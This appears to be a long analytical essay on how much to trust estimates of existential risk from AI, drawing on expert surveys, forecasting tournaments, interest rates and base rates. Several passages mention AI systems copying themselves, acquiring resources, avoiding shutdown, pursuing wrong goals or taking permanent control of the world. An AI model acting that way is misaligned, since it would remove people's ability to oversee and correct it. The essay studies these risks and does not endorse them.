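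The larger survey, by Grace and colleagues, doesn't settle the matter. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. A separate table, on the general question about good and bad outcomes, has a much bigger gap, listing 71% of those who had thought a lot and 34% of those who had thought little as giving more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. This is hard to reconcile with another table in the same appendix, where the median for that outcome is 5% in both groups, so the smaller gap of 9% versus 5% is safer to rely on. Grace and her colleagues add that thinking more about the question should improve predictions, but that worried people may also think about it more.

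Separating the two explanations would require randomly assigning who learns the arguments. Field tried something similar on a small scale, randomly giving each respondent one of four short passages: three warnings about technology and one ordinary news story. With fewer than 30 people per passage, the study could have detected only a large effect, and reading one passage is a poor substitute for knowing a literature.

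The survey does support the more limited conclusion that a researcher's low estimate is weak evidence against an argument the researcher has never encountered, because the researcher can't have found a flaw in it. Someone deciding whom to trust should look for people who learned the arguments for some reason other than already being worried, such as reviewers who were paid to assess them. Few such people exist, although participants in forecasting tournaments come close, since they are paid to study the question.

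Sceptics can make the same complaint about the other side, since the most concerned respondents in Field's survey knew slightly less about machine learning. If ignorance of safety research makes a low estimate less credible, ignorance of how the systems work should count against a high one.

### Where experts disagree most

Discussion might reduce disagreement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then can revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 79% completed all three rounds in late 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated only those they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100% among five levels of harm over the next five years.

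On average they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nobody took extra precautions. Their figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. Catastrophic harm, the top level of severity, began at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An event could reach that level and leave humanity's long-term prospects intact, so these numbers are not estimates of existential catastrophe.

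The experts broadly agreed that the typical harm would be substantial, but differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. They also disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, than about risks with clear precedents, such as cybercrime. These differences remained after they had spent three rounds reading one another's reasons. Experts probably find it hardest to agree on existential catastrophe, because it is the most extreme outcome and has no precedent.

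Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through personal referrals and an open form, and they accept that worried people may therefore have been more likely to volunteer. Letting people rate only their own specialities may have raised the numbers further.

### Judging experts by their past predictions

Another approach is to check how well people's earlier predictions turned out. Ben Garfinkel (2022) did this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought people in the effective altruism community gave too much weight to Yudkowsky's view that catastrophe is nearly certain. He was trying to work out how much Yudkowsky's opinion should count with people who can't assess the arguments for themselves, not to refute those arguments.

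In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had later been too confident that a single small project could suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world. In Garfinkel's view, someone with a history of dramatic and overconfident predictions about technology deserves less deference when he makes another one.

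Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had been very young and had since publicly rejected his early views. They also objected that Garfinkel had selected failures and underweighted successes, especially that Yudkowsky saw the importance of AI risk long before most experts did. Others thought it better to judge his arguments directly.

Telling people to judge the arguments themselves doesn't help those who defer because they can't. The reply about selection is stronger, because a handful of predictions chosen after the outcomes were known can't give a person's hit rate, and the people someone might defer to instead may have a clean record only because they made fewer predictions. Yudkowsky also deserves credit for changing his mind, though this is less reassuring if his prediction changed and his confidence didn't. Garfinkel's evidence is a fair reason not to treat Yudkowsky as far more reliable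 than other informed people, but it doesn't establish that he is less reliable.

On the same test, machine-learning researchers have erred in the other direction. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected it to take about 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics on its own. Less than three years later, the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that people were already using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades, though perhaps with more human help than the survey question allowed. The researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060 in the 2022 survey, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. Good forecasts should be about as likely to move later as earlier, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that the first dates were too late.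 However, researchers who are wrong about when AI will arrive can still be right about whether it will be dangerous.

### Laboratory leaders and staff

People who work at the leading AI companies know what unreleased systems can do and how well the safety measures work, but surveys mostly miss them. Portfolio notes that the 2024 survey probably under-represents them, because it draws on venues where their employers publish less and less.

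Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may have had better information, or they may have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress.

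Company leaders also expect much faster progress than the typical expert, and it is hard to tell which way their incentives bias them. Talk of catastrophe can make a product sound powerful and attract investors, but it can also frighten customers and invite regulation. Employees' salaries and shares depend on the company's success, which gives them a reason to play down the danger, at least to themselves.

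In September 2026, several experts publicly warned about AI catastrophe. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The L.A. Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

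The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10%.

### Are the 2026 warnings independent evidence?

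These warnings can't count as a dozen separate pieces of evidence, because the people who gave them had read the same arguments, worked with the same people and followed the same incidents. Their mistakes are therefore likely to overlap, and the 12 interviews together may be worth only a few independent opinions. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes Coxon's message as the event that prompted the others to speak. That explains the timing, but he may not have changed anyone's mind, since many of them may have held the same views for years.

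It is also unclear whom the interviewees represent. Palisade's staff admit that they approached people through their own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Many of the interviewees therefore belong with the safety researchers discussed above, and counting the two groups separately will count some people twice. Employees who stayed silent may disagree with the interviewees, or may be afraid of losing their jobs.

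Many people suspect that companies talk about extinction as a form of marketing, and Mary Phuong of DeepMind told her interviewer that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Such suspicion is harder to sustain about someone who resigns and accuses his former employers of recklessness. His resignation is evidence that he believes his warnings, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

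Signed statements are even harder to turn into a probability. In 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could sincerely sign it whether they thought the risk was 1% or 90%. Such signatures show that concern is widespread among respected scientists, but they don't help much in choosing between 5% and 50%.

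Opinion outside the companies may be shifting as well. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% preferred faster progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys used different questions, so their results don't measure a trend. An anonymous survey of all technical staff at the main companies, with the same wording as Grace's, would be more useful than more public warnings.

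### What interest rates might reveal

Financial markets offer a way to avoid choosing experts at all. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be much higher if investors expected AI to transform the world soon. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have less reason still. If everybody wants to spend and nobody wants to lend, borrowers have to pay more. A simplified version of the standard formula is:

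real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of extinction + s × expected growth

Here s measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, no extinction risk, growth of 2% and s equal to 1, the interest rate is 3%. If investors expected growth of 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. Chow and his co-authors found nothing like this in long-term rates, and concluded that investors weren't expecting either extinction or such rapid growth within about 30 years.

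Critics doubt that rates would respond so clearly. The few investors who expect transformative AI can't borrow enough to move the world's bond markets, and they could lose money for years before others agreed with them. Many people might also save more if they expected AI to take their jobs, which would push rates down. And investors who bet on extinction couldn't spend their winnings if it happened. Chow and his co-authors reply that these investors could profit earlier, when others agreed with them and rates rose, or could borrow money and enjoy it now.

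Even if markets work as well as the economists hope, a moderate risk of catastrophe would be hard to detect in interest rates. A 50% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years is about 2.3% a year, which would add about 2.3 percentage points to rates and might be noticeable. A 10% chance would add only about 0.35 points, which ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide. Low interest rates are therefore some evidence against a very high risk in the next few decades, but they are compatible with the median estimate in Grace's latest survey. Rates could also be low either because investors think AI is safe or because they think it is a long way off.

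## What forecasting tournaments found about AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get more careful estimates than surveys provide. A researcher who answers a survey about AI catastrophe may spend only a few minutes on the question, gains nothing by being accurate and never has to defend the answer. The tournament lasted from June to October and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or climate change.

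Participants had 59 questions to forecast over several rounds. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone and then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. Each superforecaster group then merged with a specialist group, and the combined groups debated the questions again before everyone submitted new forecasts.

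Tournaments normally reward people for being right, but that works poorly for questions about the year 2100, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are badly suited to a subject where feedback comes so slowly. For forecasts beyond 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also guessed what the superforecasters and the specialists would say, and those who guessed best got the highest scores. The institute also awarded prizes for well-argued explanations, which gave participants a reason to try to persuade each other.

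Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts for the superforecasters and for the 30 or so specialists in AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
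| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament called the first outcome a catastrophe and the second extinction. Neither is the same as an existential catastrophe. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left most people alive but powerless, that would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not count as either of the tournament's outcomes. Some of the arguments for the low numbers were only about extinction. Several teams pointed out, for example, that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Someone could accept this and still think that humanity was likely to lose control of its future.

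Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader pointed to a separate public survey in which people who answered in odds (such as 1 in 1,000) put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute staff member replied that the wording probably affected the tournament less, since most specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but even a far weaker effect could be as large as the eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3%.

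### Why so few people changed their minds

The institute wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much, even among the most active participants.

If the participants had considered each other epistemic peers and accepted the argument for deference, both groups should have moved their estimates a long way toward each other, even if no one found the other side's arguments convincing. Neither did, so the participants either didn't see each other as peers or didn't think peers should defer.

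Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion across too many questions. They asked each person to concentrate on at least 15, and he would rather have spent the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant commented on Astral Codex Ten that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion. The dropout rate was 51% among specialists and 19% among superforecasters.

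Participants also complained about how little the others knew. McCluskey, whose account Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and said many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype. A participant from the sceptical side had the impression that most of the worried people had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. Field's survey of experts also allowed for both accusations, which are hard to assess from a few personal accounts.

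The two groups also differed from the start. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that specialists who spend months of their spare time debating existential risk with strangers are probably unusually open to strange ideas, whereas for superforecasters this is a normal hobby. Such selection could explain why the groups' views were so far apart initially, but not why the gap persisted.

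Karger and colleagues suggest, less flatteringly, that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and done so more freely when they could not be proved wrong for decades. They say the result would be more puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as probability theory requires. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

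The pattern in the forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will be fairly harmless until it surpasses humans, and very dangerous afterwards, would also make ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones. The mistake about other people's opinions is better evidence. A person who thinks that others mostly agree with them will see little need to defer, even if they are willing to in principle.

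Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This is some evidence that the disagreement comes from general beliefs about how fragile the world is, rather than beliefs about AI.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller project only on AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study run jointly by people who disagree. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism community had suggested the worried participants. Over eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried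 participant spent 31.

The Forecasting Research Institute says in its summary of the resulting report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, that the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but the sceptics' arguments may not have caused the change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

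The definition of existential catastrophe was again narrower than usual. It covered extinction and a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. It did not cover a permanent tyranny over a rich and populous world.

The project is fairly good evidence that shallow discussion wasn't the main problem in 2022. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024) that he saw no sign that people would have agreed even after 1,000 hours. However, the institute picked these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and such people may be harder to persuade than most.

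Their main task was to find cruxes, which here meant questions that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answer would change their estimates of the risk by 2100 as much as possible. The institute gives an example of a fairly useful one. A worried person starts at 25% and thinks that some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7%. These have to average out to the starting point:

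0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A forecaster's possible later estimates of AI risk, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is, should average out to their current estimate. Otherwise, they would already expect to change their mind in a particular direction and should do so now. This applies to both the concerned forecasters and the sceptics, so if the two groups think an event is equally likely, neither can expect learning whether it happens to bring them closer together. A good crux therefore has to be something whose probability they disagree about.

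One of the best questions they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

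Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and that if it happened their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. That would still be far below the worried group's estimate. The rise is only 0.9 percentage points, but it is a tenfold increase, and it would shrink the gap between the groups from a factor of 250 to nearer 25. Whether that counts as a large change depends on whether estimates are compared by differences or by ratios, which is also the choice that separates the arithmetic mean from the geometric mean of odds.

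The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. The worried participants' strongest cruxes were mostly about alignment research. Another was whether two major powers would fight a war lasting at least a year, which Karger thought might reflect a fear that war would speed up investment in AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. They generally didn't find theoretical arguments for the risk persuasive, but said they would take notice if a demonstration confirmed one. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress on many specific abilities, which people often argue about, weren't strong cruxes for either group.

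One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. People who had hardly changed their views in response to their opponents expected to change them if their allies did. The institute thinks this is probably because a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trust would mean that surprising new information had appeared. That is a good reason to defer to allies, but it would also be a reason to take careful opponents seriously.

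### What the two groups still disagreed about

Both groups thought that by 2100 AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. But the median worried participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future by 2045, while the median sceptic thought this would take until 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for even an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

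The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, the death of half the population or very low human well-being. Karger took this to mean that much of the disagreement is about timing.

That is probably only part of the explanation. If the sceptics spread their 30% evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, nearly 20 times the 0.12% chance they gave to an existential catastrophe by then. So they must expect most of the danger to come late, or most of these outcomes to fall short of an existential catastrophe, or both. Either way, "sceptic" is a slightly misleading name for them. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

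The institute traced part of the remaining disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, it has often been fatal to others, as humans were to large mammals on most continents. Both are claims about what usually happens, so appealing to "the outside view" can't settle the disagreement. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

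### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers, according to a notice from the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute counted 172 questions in all rather than 59, presumably because it treated each date or part of a question separately. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

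| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are closely related, since the same advances in language models led to all of them. It is safer to treat them as one or two pieces of evidence, each favouring the specialists by a factor of two to four. If the results were unrelated and each column came from a single forecaster, together they would favour the specialist over the superforecaster by about 65 to 1.

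The superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists on climate technology, though both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. The specialists had expected faster technical change in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid progress, as well as knowledge of the subject.

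Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters and specialists both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change formula, but they didn't beat the trend formula.

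The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This is a reason for caution about any short-range record. A formula that always predicts no change also predicts no existential catastrophe, and its good score is not evidence for or against that prediction.

The institute also found that participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each risk by 2100.

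### Do superforecasters deserve extra weight?

Before these results came in, one could reasonably argue for trusting the superforecasters' low estimates more than the specialists' higher ones. Superforecasters have records that anyone can check, and they may be less prone to groupthink than people who work together in a small field. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating biological catastrophes, while accepting that they could be wrong.

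Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict other people's forecasts, also seemed to support the superforecasters. The participants who scored best gave lower estimates than the rest. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for specialists. Some evidence suggests that people who score well this way also make accurate short-range forecasts.

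This support is weaker than it first appears. The group of top-scoring AI specialists had five members. And as Hadshar points out, the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them knew from years of discussing forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the specialists. Being able to predict what other people think about the year 2100 also doesn't show that someone can predict what will happen then.

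The superforecasters had earned their reputation mainly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a couple of years. Tetlock had doubted that anyone could forecast usefully much further ahead. One reader of the institute's announcement noted that some of the strongest performers in another forecasting contest, including a group called Samotsvety, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. The reader admitted that the sample was very small and that there were other possible explanations.

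The accuracy study removes most of the remaining case for giving the superforecasters extra weight. They were no more accurate than the specialists on short-range questions overall, and less accurate on those about AI. Someone who wants to defer to this tournament therefore has no good reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the specialists' 3% based on who made each estimate.

These results don't show that the high estimates were right. The specialists were also surprised by AI progress, and gave the four results in the table an average probability of about 25%. More importantly, correcting a forecast of how fast AI will improve doesn't change estimates of extinction very much. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar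 degree, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% they had given for extinction from AI. The specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%. So if the superforecasters had been wrong only about the speed of progress, correcting that would still leave their estimate at a sixth of the specialists'.

This fits the adversarial collaboration in 2023, when few of the 22 participants thought that progress on specific abilities would tell them much about the risk. People who sharply changed their estimates of catastrophe because of the Mathematical Olympiad would be relying on a connection that neither camp had thought very strong.

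The lack of correlation between accuracy and risk estimates doesn't favour the high estimates either, since accurate forecasters were no more likely to hold them. It also isn't strong evidence that skill and beliefs about risk are unrelated. With only 38 questions on several subjects, luck accounts for much of the difference between forecasters' scores, so a modest relationship would be easy to miss.

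When the tournament's results appeared in 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, wrote about whether to defer to them. He had put the risk of extinction from AI at about 33%. He mostly rejected the reasons he found for dismissing the tournament's lower estimates. The incentives didn't seem bad enough to explain them, and both groups had given sensible answers to questions with clear historical data, such as those about ordinary pandemics. He thought the tournament could justify an estimate of 5% at most, or perhaps 10% after allowing for more recent progress in AI, but he could only bring himself to lower his own to 20–25%.

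Alexander's main reason for not going further was McCluskey's account of the discussions. He found it hard to defer to people after hearing their arguments, which he considered bad. Christensen's Independence principle rules this out, because Alexander was using his own view of the disputed question to judge how reliable the others were. McCluskey's impression that few participants knew much about machine learning is a more acceptable reason, because Alexander could have given it some weight whatever he thought about the risk. But it is only one person's impression of a small part of the tournament. The later benchmark results are better evidence of the same kind.

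He also joked that the superforecasters and specialists had refused to defer to each other, so anyone following their example should refuse too. This is a real problem for advocates of modest epistemology, because if they trust the participants' judgement about AI, it's not obvious why they should ignore the participants' apparent judgement that disagreement alone isn't a good reason to change an estimate.

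The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. If he does, that alone would favour the specialists by nine to one on the pace of AI. If he doesn't, the odds will barely move, because the two groups gave that outcome similar chances, 99% and 91%. The institute hopes the 2030 results will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold systematically different views about existential risk, but it leaves open how much to trust those people's forecasts for 2100.

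## Base rates and the choice of a reference class

A base rate could correct an estimate of AI risk without anyone having to decide which forecasters to trust. Kahneman's curriculum team had an expert who remembered how other teams had fared. No similar record exists for AI catastrophe, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened and nobody has yet built a machine that surpasses people at everything.

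### When the event has never happened

If people took the observed frequency at face value, they would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at zero. This can't be right, since someone who has driven for a week without an accident shouldn't conclude that accidents are impossible. The usual remedy is the rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every trial, and that you start by treating all values of this chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n trials without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is

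1 / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an event on the next trial at 1/2 when there have been no trials, 1/3 after one trial without the event, and 1/10 after eight. Each uneventful trial makes a high chance less plausible but never rules it out. You get the same answer if you add two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without, and then take the event's frequency.

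*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If none of them contained an existential catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/2,002, or about 0.05%, for the next century. Nuclear weapons have existed for eight decades, also without an existential catastrophe, so the rule gives 10% for the next decade.

These two answers are harder to reconcile than they look. Under the rule, after n trials without an event, the chance of at least one in the next m trials is m / (n + m + 1). Eight safe decades therefore imply a 53% chance of catastrophe over the next ten decades, about a thousand times the 0.05% from the longer record. The table shows how the answer changes with the starting date (dates are approximate).

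| Start of the record | Decades without a catastrophe | Chance in the next decade | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 200,000 | 0.0005% | 0.005% |
| First *Homo sapiens* | 20,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| First civilisations | 500 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Industrial revolution | 25 | 3.7% | 28% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8 | 10% | 53% |

All five records are accurate and concern the same event. The rule assumes that the chance is the same in every trial, so a record is only relevant if the danger was present throughout. The top rows make sense for asteroids, which have always been a threat, and the bottom row makes sense for nuclear war. The figures near the bottom are high mostly because the rule assumes a 1/2 chance in the first decade, and a few safe decades don't lower that estimate much.

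The 0.05% and 10% figures are not estimates of AI risk. Almost all of the 2,000 centuries passed without computers, and surviving the nuclear age shows how people have handled a weapon that can't act by itself. Someone could start a new count when AI first surpasses humans, but that record has no trials yet, so Laplace's rule of succession would give its starting value of 1/2.

### What survivors can learn from having survived

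Nobody observes their own extinction, so people looking back over human history will find an unbroken record of survival whether the risk was always tiny or their ancestors were extraordinarily lucky. If luck is a serious possibility, even the figures in the top rows of the table could be much too low.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, examined how much survivorship bias could affect estimates of extinction risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions. They first calculated bounds without correcting for the bias. If the yearly risk of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower than that. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is 10%,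 so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Over a century, these bounds come to about 0.7% and 0.1%. If the record starts with the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the second bound falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

They then allowed for survivorship, since humans could study their own past only if they avoided extinction long enough to develop language, science or whatever else this requires. Suppose that species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years, and that becoming able to study the past typically took a million years. Nearly all such species would die out too early. The few that survived long enough would have developed unusually fast, and their scientists would typically find a past of only about 1,000 years. Our own past is 200 times longer, which is strong evidence that the risk was never so high. In their simplest model of this process, the correction less than doubles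 the bounds, however slowly science tends to develop.

The reasoning fails if becoming an observer always takes a fixed time, such as 200,000 years. Every observer would then see a survival record at least that long, and the record would contain no information about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Anyone who defends a high natural risk this way must accept that humans were enormously lucky to survive, yet insist that no luck could have made them develop earlier. Some direct evidence also counts against a fixed timetable. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

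Other animals provide a further check, since human scientists could exist today whether or not most of those species had survived. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is well within the bounds. Most species of great ape also show no sign of a population crash around 74,000 years ago, at the time of the largest eruption of the past two million years. If humanity had survived that eruption only by luck, its closest relatives should have suffered more.

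The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. For newer dangers, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a rough illustration using John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between a third and a half. On that estimate, if one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious bound.

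The base rate of natural extinction is still useful for thinking about AI. If it is about 0.1% a century or less, a person who puts this century's total risk at 10% must attribute nearly all of it to new dangers. Humanity's long record of survival can't show that this person is wrong, because the record contains no information about those dangers.

### Four comparisons for AI

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo quotes someone who thought forecasters have to rely on the outside view because nobody has seen human-level AI arrive. Kokotajlo considers this backwards, since base rates work best when there are many past cases to count. He distinguishes a reference class, which needs a large sample and a close resemblance, from an analogy, which needs less of both. By that standard, the four comparisons people most often propose for AI are all closer to analogies.

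One possible reference class for AI is new technologies. People feared many that turned out to be manageable, and none has destroyed humanity. AI resembles them in that companies develop it for profit, customers adopt it when it is useful, and governments can regulate it. The resemblance is weakest for the systems that worry people most, which would make plans and pursue goals without anyone directing them. It is also unclear how many technologies to count. The rule of succession gives a 4.5% chance that the next one destroys humanity if there have been 20 comparable technologies, and 0.01% if there have been 10,000. The historical record does not determine which count is right. A list of only nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would look much less reassuring.

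**Species displaced by more capable ones.** Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their intelligence, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. The comparison with AI assumes that greater intelligence brings control, and that whoever has control may have little use for the previous occupants. However, natural selection shaped humans to compete for food and territory, whereas developers choose how to train an AI system and can test it before release. Most of the relevant extinctions also share a single cause, the spread of humans, so they are closer to one observation than to hundreds. Many species less intelligent than humans are still alive.

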